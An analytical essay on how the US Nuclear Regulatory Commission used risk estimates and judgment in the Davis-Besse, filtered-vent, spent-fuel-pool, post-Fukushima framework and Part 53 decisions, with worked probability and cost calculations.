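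The fullest account of what happened next is GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The NRC staff estimated a 1 in 50 chance per year that a cracked nozzle would cause a medium-sized leak, and a 1 in 370 chance that such a leak would damage the core:

1 in 50 × 1 in 370 = 5.4 in 100,000 per year

The staff then scaled this down to the seven weeks of extra operation that it eventually allowed, and reported an added risk of about 5 in a million. (The multiplication gives about 7 in a million.)

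GAO and the NRC disagreed about which figure to compare with the guidelines. GAO's consultants used the yearly rate, which is more than five times the largest increase the staff would normally consider under Regulatory Guide 1.174. The NRC (2004) replied that the yearly rate was only an intermediate step, since nobody had proposed running the plant for another year, and that the staff's estimate of 5 in a million was acceptable. This was at least consistent with how the agency grades inspection findings, where it also averages short-lived risks over a year. But yearly averages can obscure brief periods of high risk, so the NRC has a separate guideline for equipment outages of 5 in 10 million, a tenth of the staff's estimate. GAO cited that guideline, but the NRC answered that it did not apply to cracked nozzles, which left the agency with no agreed limit for this kind of temporary danger.

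The staff's judgment was at first much less favorable than its final estimate. In mid-September 2001, the staff assessed continued operation against the five principles of Regulatory Guide 1.174 and found that the plant met only the first, compliance with regulations. The required inspections did not involve removing the insulation above the lid, so the staff could not be sure about defense in depth, safety margins or monitoring. The risk estimate was close to unacceptable and highly uncertain. In one assessment, which the antinuclear group NIRS later reproduced, the staff estimated the increase in core damage frequency (CDF) at between 1.1 and 130 in a million. Later that fall, the staff concluded that the plant probably did not meet the first principle either. Its license allowed no leakage through the reactor's pressure boundary, and all six other reactors from the same manufacturer had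 leaking nozzles.

On November 21 the head of the NRC's reactor office sent the commissioners a draft shutdown order. Eight days later he accepted a compromise under which FirstEnergy would shut down by February 16, lower the reactor's operating temperature by seven degrees Fahrenheit, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed. One NRC official told GAO that the measures were "window dressing". The staff gave real weight only to the dedicated operator, and later learned that the operator would have other duties.

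Officials gave GAO different accounts of how much the risk estimate had mattered. One had ignored it. Another had favored a shutdown because the data were too thin to support a probability, and others had accepted the February date largely because of the estimate. Nobody kept a record of the meeting where the agency made its decision, and the staff took a year to send FirstEnergy a written assessment. That assessment found that four of the principles were met. According to the NRC's reply to GAO, the fifth, monitoring, was irrelevant to such a short period.

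The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had largely driven the decision, and that the staff had in effect demanded "absolute proof" of danger before acting. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, NRC chairman Meserve (2003) rejected both findings on behalf of the Commission. He wrote that the expert staff had agreed unanimously that there was no significant safety concern, and that the agency would have issued the order if FirstEnergy had failed to justify the delay. GAO found nothing in the agency's records to support or refute the claim about FirstEnergy's costs.

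After the shutdown, workers found three cracked nozzles, about what the staff had predicted. In March 2002, after removing some 900 pounds of boric acid deposits, they also found a pineapple-sized cavity in the lid, where acid from leaking coolant had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining, less than a third of an inch thick and not meant to hold pressure, still kept the coolant in, and it had begun to bulge and crack.

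Meserve called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to judge the decision by corrosion that nobody knew about. He had a point about the cracks, because the staff had estimated the accident they could cause reasonably well. NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) put the frequency of a nozzle ejection at 1 in 100 per year, half the staff's original figure. But the staff had left out a worse accident, a leak through the corroded lid. The analysis estimated a combined frequency of about 1 in 5 per year for leaks of all sizes, almost all of them from the lid. It put the overall probability of core damage at 6 in 1,000 for the year before the discovery. That figure is not directly comparable with the seven-week estimate, because it includes two other defects that were found later in 2002: debris that could clog the emergency sump, and pumps that the debris could ruin. The damaged lid alone added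 more than 1 in 10,000.

GAO's consultants thought the staff should have anticipated the corrosion, since French plants had already reported it. In an internal memo of 1994, the NRC had considered acid eating into the lid but set the problem aside because the damage would take at least six to nine years to become dangerous. FirstEnergy later concluded that the worst nozzle had probably leaked for six to eight years. The NRC replied that leaks at similar plants had left only dry, harmless crystals, and that it had understood from FirstEnergy that workers had tried to clean the lid. It added, correctly, that a shutdown on December 31 would have revealed the same cavity, but the earlier shutdown would also have ended the danger seven weeks sooner.

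GAO recommended specific guidance for ordering a shutdown, including how much weight to give each factor, but did not necessarily fault the decision itself. The NRC declined, arguing that its rules covered the vast majority of cases and that senior managers had to judge the rest. Fixed weights would probably not have changed the result, because the staff would have applied them to the same incomplete information. A written record would have been more useful, because officials would have had to explain how a plant that failed four principles in September satisfied them by December.

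### Filtered containment vents, 2012–2015

Thirty-one US boiling water reactors had Mark I or Mark II containments, which are small enough for pressure to build up quickly in an accident. Operators may have to vent gas to keep such a containment from bursting. If the core is already damaged, the gas carries radioactive material, and a filter could trap much of it.

In March 2012 the NRC ordered these plants to have reliable vents, but only for conditions short of a severe accident. That November the staff gave the commissioners four options in SECY-12-0157, which the NRC (2012) summarized in a briefing. The commissioners could leave the order as it was, require vents that would work in a severe accident, require both those vents and filters, or set a performance standard and let each owner decide how to meet it.

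The staff estimated that a filtered vent would cost about $15 million per reactor. The benefits they could quantify were smaller, so the calculation did not support filters.

The staff recommended filters anyway, concluding that "the combination of quantitative and qualitative factors" best supported them. Pilgrim Watch, a citizens' group that favored the proposal, quoted that conclusion in its comments. The qualitative factors included defense in depth and uncertainty about how an accident would unfold. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Hearing on Filtered Containment Vents* quotes the staff's further argument that venting would help in the vast majority of severe accidents at these plants, and that requiring filters was the quickest and most predictable option. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards preferred the performance standard.

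According to the NRC's summary of a later public meeting, a representative of the Nuclear Energy Institute complained that the staff had listed its qualitative factors without relating them to its numbers. The complaint was fair, because without a rough value for defense in depth, nobody can tell whether it makes up for a shortfall of $1 million or $14 million.

In March 2013, the Commission required vents that would work in a severe accident and gave the staff a year to prepare the technical basis for a possible rule on filtering, as ENR's *NRC Moves on a Post-Fukushima Recommendation* reports. Only Chairman Allison Macfarlane supported ordering filters immediately. Beyond Nuclear's *NRC Commissioners Vote Down Their Staff Recommendation* counts the vote as 4–1 against such an order, with three of the four preferring to address filtering through rulemaking. Common Dreams' *Nuclear Regulator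 Majority Vote Disregards Agency Staff Safety Recommendation* (2013) counts it as 3–2, apparently because it groups one of those three, William Ostendorff, with Macfarlane.

In 2015 the staff found that the risk of fatal cancer near these plants was already far below the quantitative health objective (QHO), so further requirements would not substantially increase safety. That August the Commission ended the rulemaking without issuing a rule and left the vent order in place. By then plant owners intended to pump water into the containment after core damage, which would cool the molten fuel and capture some of the radioactive material.

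The test that ended the rulemaking was poorly suited to judging filters, because much of a filter's value lies in keeping land habitable, and the cancer objective does not measure that.

### Spent fuel pools, 2013–2014

Most US reactors keep their used fuel tightly packed in pools, where it could catch fire if an earthquake drained the water. Critics wanted owners to move all fuel more than five years old into dry casks, leaving less in the pool to burn.

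The staff rejected the idea in November 2013, in NRC's *COMSECY-13-0030 Staff Evaluation and Recommendation for Japan Lessons-Learned Tier 3 Issue*. For its safety-goal screen it multiplied a deliberately high frequency of pool accidents by a neighbor's chance of dying of cancer after one:

3.5 in 100,000 × 4.4 in 10,000 = 1.5 in 100 million per year

That is less than 1% of the cancer objective, so even eliminating the risk would not be a substantial safety improvement by this measure. The proposal also failed the cost-benefit test in the staff's main cases. It passed in some sensitivity cases, which combined assumptions such as a higher value per person-rem and the inclusion of harm beyond 50 miles. Even so, a proposal that fails the screen normally goes no further, whatever its cost-benefit results. A staff manager told the advisory committee that the cost-benefit work was additional information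 for the Commission, according to an NRC transcript.

The two tests can diverge widely because they measure different things. The staff estimated that a pool fire at an average site would cause about $125 billion in damage and that emptying a pool of its older fuel would cost about $50 million. Suppose that the transfer prevented nearly all the damage, and that fires were as frequent as the screen assumed:

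3.5 in 100,000 × $125 billion = $4.4 million per year

Over 20 years, preventing that loss would be worth about $65 million at a 3% discount rate and $46 million at 7%. The proposal would pass at 3% and narrowly fail at 7%, but it falls far short of the health screen at any discount rate. The results differ because a fire that forces people to leave can be extremely expensive while giving each of them only a small dose.

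The advisory committee found the screening analysis adequate, according to a letter published by the NRC, but outside critics attacked the study at a Commission briefing in January 2014. Commissioner George Apostolakis told them that "it's a regulatory decision we're making here" and asked for a reason that would overturn the decision, not just improve the study, as ExchangeMonitor's *RadWaste Vol. 7 No. 1* reports. Macfarlane had co-written a 2003 paper criticizing the dense storage of spent fuel in pools.

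In May 2014 the Commission voted 4–1 to close the issue of whether to speed up the transfer of spent fuel to dry casks. *NRC Decides Against Expedited Transfer of SNF to Dry Casks* (Dillon, 2014) reports that most commissioners thought the added safety did not justify the cost. According to the Commission's memorandum, it also asked for a better explanation of why a cheaper measure, known as "1 x 8", would not increase safety substantially. Under "1 x 8", operators surround each newly discharged fuel assembly with eight older, cooler ones, which absorb some of its heat.

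In *Chairman Macfarlane's Comments on COMSECY-13-0030*, Macfarlane marked her ballot both "approved" and "disapproved". She did not necessarily support moving all the older fuel within five years, and doubted that the industry had the equipment to do it by 2019. In comments that NIRS quotes, she objected that the staff had offered the Commission only further analysis of that one program. Her objection was to the narrow range of options, not to the calculations. If most of the benefit comes from moving part of the fuel, or from rearranging it, a partial program could be worthwhile even if the full one is not.

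Edwin Lyman, Michael Schoeppner and Frank von Hippel criticized the NRC's calculation in *Science* in 2017. Lyman and von Hippel had co-authored the 2003 paper, and von Hippel had also served on the Lewis review of WASH-1400. The three objected that the NRC had left out terrorism, ignored contamination more than 50 miles away, and assumed that all contaminated areas could be cleaned up within a year. They estimated the damage from a major fire at about $2 trillion, 16 times the staff's average of $125 billion. Over 20 years and before discounting, a $50 million transfer that prevents a $125 billion loss pays for itself if fires happen more than once in 50,000 years. If the loss is $2 trillion, the threshold falls to once in 800,000 years.

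The NRC did not reopen the issue. At the January 2014 briefing, it had defended its analysis by saying that its conservative assumptions increased the calculated benefits of moving the fuel (NRC, 2014). That is a reasonable answer to doubts about how often earthquakes would drain a pool. It is a weaker answer to concerns about terrorism and distant contamination, because a pessimistic value for one input may not make up for leaving out another.

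The critics' damage figures, even if correct, would not have changed the result of the screen, which considers only the risk to an average person near the plant. Their objection was therefore really to the safety goals, which set no limit on total harm and exclude sabotage.

### The guidance on qualitative factors

When the Commission turned down an immediate order for filters in 2013, it also told the staff to seek detailed guidance on the use of qualitative factors. The staff's response, SECY-14-0087, came from its executive director, Satorius (2014), in *Qualitative Consideration of Factors in the Development of Regulatory Analyses*. He distinguished four situations:

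- The staff can put only the costs in dollars and has to describe the benefits in words, as with many security rules.
- The quantified benefits already exceed the costs, and the qualitative factors strengthen the case.
- The quantified benefits fall short, and the staff relies on qualitative factors to justify the proposal anyway.
- The staff lists minor qualitative factors but leaves the Commission to weigh them.

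Filtered vents belonged to the third, controversial group. Satorius defended considering qualitative factors, which the staff had done in most of its regulatory and backfit analyses. The Commission had said in 1993 that such factors could help show a substantial increase in safety. But he acknowledged a perception that the staff could weigh them arbitrarily, and asked whether different employees with the same information would make the same recommendation.

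His remedy was a set of methods for relating judgments to numbers. One of them, threshold analysis, works out how large an unknown benefit would have to be for a proposal to break even. Suppose that a reactor with 20 years left to run has a CDF of 2 in 100,000. Its chance of a core-damage accident in that time is about 4 in 10,000, so a $15 million filter breaks even before discounting if it averts at least:

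$15 million ÷ 0.0004 = $37.5 billion per accident

Officials could then argue about whether a filter would prevent that much harm, which is an easier question than what defense in depth is worth, though they would still need judgment to answer it. One disadvantage Satorius listed was that a formal process might make subjective choices look objective.

The Commission approved the plan on March 4, 2015, but told the staff to quantify as much as possible and to use qualitative factors only in limited cases where quantification was impossible or impractical. This makes recommendations like the one on filters harder to justify. It also favors weak numbers over well-founded judgments, since the existing guidelines already preferred "inexact quantification with large uncertainties" to no quantification. As Davis-Besse showed, a regulator who follows that preference has to be especially careful about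 what the number omits.

### Whether judgment corrected the numbers

Judgment did not lead the NRC to demand more safety than its calculations supported in any of these cases. With the vents, the staff tried to correct the numbers, and the Commission largely overruled the staff, though it did require sturdier vents. With spent fuel, the staff's judgment agreed with the screen, and Macfarlane and the outside critics were overruled.

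Davis-Besse is the only case in which officials may have used a number to justify a decision they had made for other reasons, though the evidence does not settle whether they did. The inspector general's finding about money suggests that they did, as does a change in the staff's view of the five principles that no surviving record explains. But some officials said they had relied on the estimate in good faith, and one who supported the delay said he had not used it at all.

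All three decisions also spared plant owners a cost that someone at the NRC had wanted to impose. For vents and spent fuel, this was partly because the Backfit Rule requires the agency to justify new requirements. Davis-Besse should have been different, because Regulatory Guide 1.174 puts the burden of proof on the licensee. If the inspector general was right, the staff reversed that burden by looking for proof of a leak, which only a shutdown could provide. The staff treated uncertainty as a reason to wait, even though the top of its own range, 130 in a million, was a good reason to inspect promptly.

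The Davis-Besse inspection revealed within weeks what the staff's estimate had left out. An error in either of the other two calculations could go unnoticed for decades, because no inspection can show how often a spent fuel pool will catch fire or a containment will need a filter.

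## Proposals after Fukushima to rebuild regulation around risk management

Filtered vents would have helped only in accidents beyond the design basis. A plant's owner must show by deterministic analysis that the plant can withstand the accidents within the design basis. The NRC regulated some of the more severe accidents beyond it but had no settled method of choosing which ones. In 2011 and 2012, two groups inside the agency proposed rebuilding its rules to supply a method. By March 2016 the Commission had declined to adopt either plan.

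### Rules and voluntary measures

Soon after the Fukushima accident, the Commission gave a group of senior staff, the Near-Term Task Force, 90 days to review the agency's regulations. The group published its report, *Enhancing Reactor Safety in the 21st Century*, in July 2011. It thought a similar accident was unlikely in the United States, but complained of a "patchwork of regulatory requirements" that had grown "piece-by-piece over the decades" (quoted in Public Citizen's *NRC's Task Force Recommends Changes to Reactor Safety Requirements*).

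Some of the pieces were NRC regulations on station blackouts, failures of the automatic shutdown system, explosive gas in the containment, and the loss of large areas of a plant. Other pieces were voluntary. For example, plant owners had agreed among themselves to write guidelines for operators to follow in a severe accident, but the NRC had little power to enforce them. After Fukushima, inspectors found that some owners had treated the guidelines less rigorously than others, though the task force did not conclude that the guidelines would have failed.

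Voluntary measures can also weaken the case for a rule. Suppose one of them lowers a plant's CDF from 5 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. If the staff includes the measure when it calculates the plant's present risk, a rule making the measure compulsory appears to have no benefit and fails the Backfit Rule's tests. The owner could later let the measure lapse without breaking any rule, and CDF would return to 5 in 100,000.

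The task force called the NRC's approach "incomplete without a strong program for dealing with the unexpected". Its first recommendation was a "logical, systematic, and coherent regulatory framework for adequate protection" that would balance defense in depth against risk. The Commission would issue a policy statement and then write rules for an extended design basis. The staff would give defense in depth more weight in its cost-benefit guidelines and search older plant-by-plant risk studies for weaknesses that needed new requirements. The framework would not itself create or remove any requirement, but the policy statement would treat the extended design basis as essential to adequate protection, and the NRC may not consider cost when deciding what adequate protection requires.

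### The 2012 framework

The second group had started work shortly before the accident. Chairman Gregory Jaczko had asked Commissioner George Apostolakis to consider how the NRC should regulate all its licensees, from reactor operators to users of medical isotopes, in 10 to 15 years. In *A Proposed Risk Management Regulatory Framework* (NUREG-2150), Apostolakis, Lui and colleagues (2012) proposed that the Commission declare risk management to be the agency's objective. They saw this as an evolution of existing practice, since every NRC program already managed risk in some way.

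The group's risk management goal combined defense in depth with risk assessment. A licensee would need suitable barriers, controls and trained people, and the risk from a failure of these protections would have to be acceptably low. The group had found that defense in depth served the agency well, but that officials applied it inconsistently and had no guidance on how much was sufficient. Calculating the risk that remains after each layer lets them judge when no more layers are needed.

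For example, suppose water gets past a plant's flood wall once in 1,000 years, and the backup pumps behind the wall then fail one time in 20. The core would be damaged 5 times in 100,000 years. If officials considered 1 in 100,000 acceptable, the plant would need another layer that works at least four times out of five, but no further layers. Since defense in depth also guards against mistakes in such calculations, Apostolakis and colleagues kept traditional engineering analysis alongside the risk assessment and did not insist that "acceptably low" always be a number. They conceded that the approach might require new numerical guidelines and would need a long-term commitment from the Commission.

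For power reactors, the group wanted a regulation establishing a new "design-enhancement" category for events between the design basis and the remaining risk that needs no special rules. In the version that *Recommendations on Issues Related to Implementation of a Risk Management Regulatory Framework* (McCree, 2015) describes, every owner would have had to maintain a PRA that met NRC criteria, and further criteria would have determined which events belonged in the category. The group had considered letting the NRC draw up one list of events for all plants, but did not recommend it because a general list could miss a particular plant's weaknesses.

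### How the treatment of a long blackout would have changed

A station blackout lasting days illustrates the difference. Under the existing system, the NRC required plants to cope with a blackout of limited length and justified the rule as a safety improvement worth its cost. After Fukushima, it ordered every plant to prepare for a much longer loss of power, this time on the grounds of adequate protection. The staff then had to work out, with little guidance, what quality standards the new portable pumps and generators should meet.

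Under the 2012 plan, each owner would have used its own PRA to estimate how often a long blackout would occur at its site and what would follow. If the result met the NRC's criteria, the owner would have had to reduce the risk under standards written for the whole category. Otherwise, the event would have counted as remaining risk at that plant.

This could catch problems that a general rule misses. Take ten invented plants where flooding could cause a long blackout. At one, beside a river, such blackouts damage the core 30 times in a million reactor-years, and at each of the other nine they do so 0.1 times. If a proposed rule would prevent all this damage, the average reduction in CDF is:

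(30 + 9 × 0.1) ÷ 10 = 3.1 in a million per reactor-year

The NRC's safety-goal screen normally rejects a reduction that small if the containments are unlikely to fail early. If the staff had considered the plant by the river alone, the decision would have gone to managers. The staff could get the same result by proposing a rule only for plants beside rivers, but it would first have to know that rivers were the problem.

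### The staff's smaller version

The staff took until December 2013 to respond to the task force's first recommendation. In SECY-13-0132, Satorius (2013), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff Recommendation for the Disposition of Recommendation 1*, proposed three "improvement activities":

- **A "design-basis extension" category.** Internal guidance would list what any future rule for severe accidents should cover, such as performance goals, equipment quality, record-keeping and reporting.
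- **A policy on defense in depth.** The Commission would define the term, and the staff would write criteria for deciding when a plant has enough.
- **Closer attention to voluntary measures.** The staff would check the most important existing ones, and would count a measure in its cost-benefit analyses only if owners were highly likely to maintain it.

The new category would apply only to future rules, and owners would not need PRAs for it. Satorius doubted that a search for weaknesses at individual plants would increase safety substantially, as the Backfit Rule requires. The NRC had ordered such a search in 1988, inspectors routinely looked for weaknesses, and owners were already reassessing their earthquake and flood hazards because of Fukushima.

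Those earlier searches are a fair reason to expect less from another one. But any search is hard to justify under this test, because nobody can show in advance how much risk an undiscovered weakness adds. Apostolakis also complained that the staff had included the cost of fire and earthquake PRAs that owners were developing anyway, and had counted only the benefits of PRAs to its own proposals. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards thought the staff's discussion of costs seemed biased toward limited use of PRA.

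Satorius said that none of the three activities was needed to keep reactors safe, and called leaving the system alone "viable and acceptable". These candid statements made the proposals easy to reject.

### The votes of 2014

The NRC voting record of May 2014 shows that only one of the five commissioners supported the staff's whole package as written.

| Commissioner | New category | Policy on defense in depth | Voluntary measures |
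|---|---|---|---|
| Allison Macfarlane (chairman) | fold into the work on NUREG-2150 | fold into the work on NUREG-2150 | yes |
| Kristine Svinicki | no | no | no |
| George Apostolakis | not as proposed | decide with NUREG-2150 | yes |
| William Magwood | no | wait for NUREG-2150 | only check existing measures |
| William Ostendorff | yes | yes | yes |

Apostolakis opposed the new category because it did too little. He doubted that it would make regulation clearer without guidance on which events belonged in it. Macfarlane worried that a category for future rules would not address the task force's concerns about existing plants.

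Svinicki thought the package did too much. She wrote that the staff's claim of modest costs "defies credulity", because the NRC had recently underestimated the cost of several regulatory changes by orders of magnitude. She also objected on legal grounds to creating the category through internal guidance, which the staff had chosen partly to save money. She argued that this would bypass the public process required for a regulation, and that the staff would in effect be redefining adequate protection, which was the Commission's job.

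Magwood called the middle category "pointless, extraneous, and confusing" because the portable equipment that the NRC had ordered after Fukushima was meant to help in many kinds of emergency, whatever their cause or size. His argument works for a pump that can be connected after any accident, but less well for the building where the pump is stored, because someone still has to decide how large a flood the building should withstand.

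The commissioners also disagreed about defense in depth. Svinicki valued the lack of a fixed formula because it let officials adapt the idea to each case. At a briefing that January, Tony Pietrangelo of the Nuclear Energy Institute had compared defense in depth to adequate protection, which is "not defined anywhere either". He was open to explaining defense in depth better in Regulatory Guide 1.174. Ostendorff, who thought the existing system worked well, still wanted more guidance because so little existed.

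Svinicki and Magwood feared that more oversight of voluntary measures would discourage owners from volunteering. Magwood added that NRC inspectors already checked the most important measure, on risk during shutdowns, every time a plant shut down. All the commissioners except Svinicki supported checking how well owners were carrying out the most important of the other measures.

Roy Linthicum of Exelon, who led an industry group of plant owners working on risk, told the commissioners that even similar plants could have very different risks. His group feared that the staff's plan would add rules without letting owners use their PRAs to escape requirements that did little for safety. He said a plan that offered such relief would give owners a reason to build better PRAs. Robert Budnitz, one of the Lewis reviewers of 1978, also wanted more than the staff proposed. He urged a long-term program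 in a letter he wrote as a private citizen (Budnitz (2013), *Robert Budnitz letter to NRC on SECY-13-0132*), and the agency agreed in reply that the staff's proposals did not amount to one.

The Commission closed the task force's first recommendation on May 19, 2014. It told the staff to reconsider the new category and the policy on defense in depth as part of the response to NUREG-2150.

### The decision of 2016

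The NRC staff answered in December 2015, in SECY-15-0168, after Jaczko and Apostolakis had both left the Commission. McCree, the new head of the staff, recommended keeping the existing system and improving it gradually. He argued that the 1986 safety goals, the 1995 policy on PRA and Regulatory Guide 1.174 already supplied most of what NUREG-2150 had proposed.

McCree rejected compulsory PRAs because of the cost of upgrading each one to the standard needed for major license changes and keeping it there. He also rejected a voluntary version, which would have let an owner with a good enough PRA change how it dealt with some accidents without seeking an exemption, but would have required it to reduce any significant risks the PRA revealed. The advisory committee wanted the staff to develop this option with licensees. McCree found little support for it among commenters, and the people who would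 have done the work were busy with other projects.

Only four commenters, including the Nuclear Energy Institute and two companies, addressed keeping the existing system, and all of them supported it. The three who commented on criteria for defense in depth all wanted the NRC to develop them, but the staff decided against it. The staff estimated that the work would take 6.3 staff-years for reactors alone. A staff member who formally dissented thought that 1 to 1.5 staff-years would cover the entire agency. The NRC's lawyers also thought the staff might be overestimating the work, and said that clear criteria would save work and strengthen the agency's position in court. Even the higher estimate was small for an agency with more than 3,000 employees, so cost was a much better reason for rejecting compulsory PRAs than for leaving defense in depth undefined.

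The Commission kept the existing system in a decision dated March 9, 2016 (NRC, *Staff Requirements Memoranda (SRM) for 2015 Commission Papers*). It did not adopt an agency-wide policy on risk management or create a new category of accidents.

### The cost of replacing a system that works

The main argument for keeping the mixture was that it had worked after Fukushima. The NRC had issued orders and started work on new rules without a new framework, and licensees and staff knew the existing process. This is good evidence that the agency can respond to an accident, but weaker evidence that it can find the next serious hazard before an accident happens, which was the task force's concern. PRAs at every plant might have helped, but they can also omit a hazard that nobody has thought of.

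A single principle also had to satisfy people with different aims. Owners wanted relief from old requirements in return for the expense of a PRA, while Macfarlane wanted more attention to severe accidents at existing plants. McCree reported that the staff had not found the agreements and commitments needed for the long-term plan. The existing mixture did not require such agreement because officials could settle each issue separately.

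Waiting for a general solution also delayed a smaller change. In March 2011 the Commission had asked for clearer language on defense in depth in Regulatory Guide 1.174. The staff largely finished the revision that year but held it back until the Commission had decided on the larger proposals. The clearer language appeared in the 2018 edition.

Other parts of the proposals also came back separately. The NRC merged several of its post-Fukushima rulemakings to produce a "more coherent set of requirements" for accidents beyond the design basis (NRC, 2014). The Commission decided on the final rule in January 2019. In 2026, the NRC proposed alternatives to prescriptive requirements, and these alternatives resemble the voluntary option McCree had turned down.

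McCree expected a framework like NUREG-2150's to be most useful for new reactors with unconventional designs. These reactors would have no existing license to rewrite, and developers using the NRC's newer licensing process already had to produce a PRA. The agency later took up the idea for new reactors in a separate set of regulations called Part 53.

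## Putting a risk measure into the rules for new reactors

Part 53 is the first set of NRC licensing rules to require a measure of a plant's total risk. The Commission approved the final rule on March 25, 2026, seven years after Congress called for new rules for advanced reactors, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Developers may use Part 53 instead of the older Parts 50 and 52.

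An applicant under Part 53 proposes a measure of the plant's total risk and an objective for how low that risk must be, and the NRC must accept both. The plant must meet the objective to comply with the rule, and it must also satisfy everything else in Part 53 before the NRC can find adequate protection.

### What an applicant has to show

eCFR's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), part of the online edition of federal regulations, requires the applicant's analysis to include "comprehensive risk metrics" that satisfy "associated risk performance objectives" and provide "an appropriate level of safety". A metric is a quantity, such as a neighbor's yearly chance of dying of cancer because of the plant, and its objective is the value it must not exceed. The rule does not specify which metrics to use or what their objectives should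 be.

The metric covers more than core damage frequency (CDF) and large early release frequency (LERF) do. The Commission wanted it to approximate, as far as practicable, the risk from the whole facility in every operating state and from every hazard. Part 53 also defines a plant to include all its reactors and other sources of radiation. The total should therefore include the risk to neighbors from all of the plant's reactors and from its spent fuel.

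The rule keeps a deterministic test beside the risk metric. The designer selects design-basis accidents and assumes that only safety-related equipment and approved human actions are available to control them. Under conservative assumptions, a person at the edge of the area the plant controls must receive no more than 25 rem in any two-hour period. One commenter, John Parillo, preferred a limit of 10 rem because he thought 25 could seriously harm pregnant women and children. The NRC (2026) responded that the 25 rem figure was a tool for choosing safety equipment and not an acceptable dose.

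The final version, in eCFR's *Design and Analysis Requirements* (2026), lets applicants calculate risk with a PRA, "other systematic risk evaluations" or a combination. They may use simplified or worst-case estimates for some hazards if they can justify doing so. But the NRC said that worst-case estimates or traditional deterministic analyses would not be enough on their own, because they do not show which accidents contribute most to the risk.

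### How the health objectives left the rule

The draft that the staff sent the commissioners in 2023 would have made the quantitative health objectives (QHOs) binding on each plant. Commissioner Annie Caputo struck them out. She argued in *Summary of Commissioner Caputo's Substantive Edits to SECY-23-0021* that they would have been risk-based limits, contrary to the Commission's policy since 1990 of applying the safety goals generically rather than to particular plants. She also argued that the NRC must consider costs in any regulatory action not needed for adequate protection, and that risk-based regulation is inconsistent with this duty.

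She raises a real legal difficulty. If the QHOs were part of adequate protection, the Commission would have defined that standard numerically, which it had always refused to do. If they were not, the agency would have to justify their cost, and a fixed limit does not let it consider whether the last reduction in risk is worth the money. The difficulty is smaller when the rules are optional, because a developer who finds the limit too expensive can apply under the older rules.

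The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Charts a Path Forward on Part 53* gives another reason for removing the QHOs. The institute, a research group that favors nuclear power, argued that nobody could comply with them because the health effects they limit are too small to measure while a plant is running. The institute is right that these effects can't be measured, but the NRC has always tested the QHOs by calculation. The objection would also apply to almost any other health objective strict enough to be useful.

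The Commission removed the QHOs in March 2024. Its secretary, Carrie Safford (2024), wrote in a memorandum to the staff that applicants would propose their own metric and explain the method and assumptions behind it. NRC approval of the metric would not be "by itself, an indicator of adequate protection". The Commission also asked the staff to look for ways to stop licensees from changing an approved metric without permission, which would prevent a company from switching to a more favorable one when its results got worse.

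The Commission did not want to require licensees to meet the metric continuously. Suppose a plant gets its license with a calculated cancer risk of 1.5 in a million per year and an objective of 2 in a million. Part 53 requires the owner to update the risk analysis at least every five years. If an update with new earthquake data raised the figure to 3 in a million, the plant would not automatically be in violation. The NRC could use the new figure when deciding whether to order a backfit, but the Commission had not settled what should happen when a plant exceeds an objective. It told the staff to explore the question in simulated cases.

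The NRC still cites the QHOs with the final rule as one acceptable option, so an applicant can now choose to have its plant judged by goals that the Commission had kept out of individual licensing decisions.

### The method behind the rule

An applicant can combine all these tests using an older method, NEI 18-04, which the Nuclear Energy Institute published in 2019 after a project that involved the Department of Energy. The NRC staff endorsed it in Regulatory Guide 1.233. It was written for reactors that are not cooled by water, some of which have no solid core and so can't be described by a CDF.

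Analysts first group accident sequences into event families, which share a similar cause, plant response and release. They plot each family on a chart by its yearly frequency and by the dose that a person at the site boundary would receive over 30 days. A target line gives the highest dose for each frequency. These are three points on it:

| Frequency per plant-year | Highest dose at the site boundary |
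|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 rem |
| 1 in 10,000 | 25 rem |
| 5 in 10 million | 750 rem |

A dose of 750 rem would kill most people, and the frequency paired with it equals the limit in the prompt-death objective. Frequencies are per plant-year, so a site with several small reactors does not get a separate allowance for each.

Take an invented plant where a coolant pipe leaks once in 50 years and the filters that should catch the escaping radioactive material fail one time in 20:

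0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 per plant-year

The analysts calculate a dose of 0.5 rem at the site boundary. Both scales on the chart are logarithmic, so a frequency of 1 in 1,000 lies halfway between the table's first two rows, and the limit there is 5 rem. The family's dose is a tenth of that. If leaks turned out to be ten times as frequent, the limit would fall to 1 rem and the family would still pass, but it would fail if the dose were also ten times as high.

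The deterministic analysis then ignores how rare the accident is. Suppose the 0.5 rem figure relies on a backup cooling system that is not classified as safety-related. The designer has to assume this system is unavailable, and calculates a dose of 6 rem under conservative assumptions, well below 25 rem. If the result were 30 rem, the designer could classify the backup system as safety-related, which would bring stricter quality requirements, or change the design.

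Next comes the total. At the EPA's cancer risk of 5.8 in 10,000 per rem, and assuming that the average dose within 10 miles is a tenth of the dose at the boundary, this family adds:

0.001 × 0.05 rem × 5.8 in 10,000 per rem = 2.9 in 100 million per year

That is about 1.5% of the cancer objective. Seventy such families would together exceed the objective even if each were far below the target line, so checking each family against the chart is no substitute for adding up their risks.

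Finally, reviewers consider defense in depth. They might find that the low doses in every family depend on the same ceramic coating around the fuel. If the coating had an undiscovered manufacturing flaw, all the estimates would be wrong. Part 53 addresses this by forbidding a safety analysis that relies exclusively on one "engineered design feature", human action or program. According to the NRC, a designer can still take credit for inherent characteristics, such as a chain reaction that slows down when the fuel gets hot. Someone must judge whether a particular protection is inherent or engineered.

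Part 53 uses the method's categories of accidents but not its numbers. It describes "unlikely" events as infrequent rather than rare, and "very unlikely" ones as rare, and leaves applicants to propose the boundaries. The proposed rule would also have required a licensee to get NRC approval for a change that altered a margin by 25%. Romney Duffey, a commenter, warned that companies might respond by never claiming large margins. The NRC agreed that a specific figure could cause problems and left the matter to guidance.

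### The dispute over "safe enough"

The NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2024), the proposed version of Part 53, drew 152 submissions. Several disputed how much should depend on the new risk measure.

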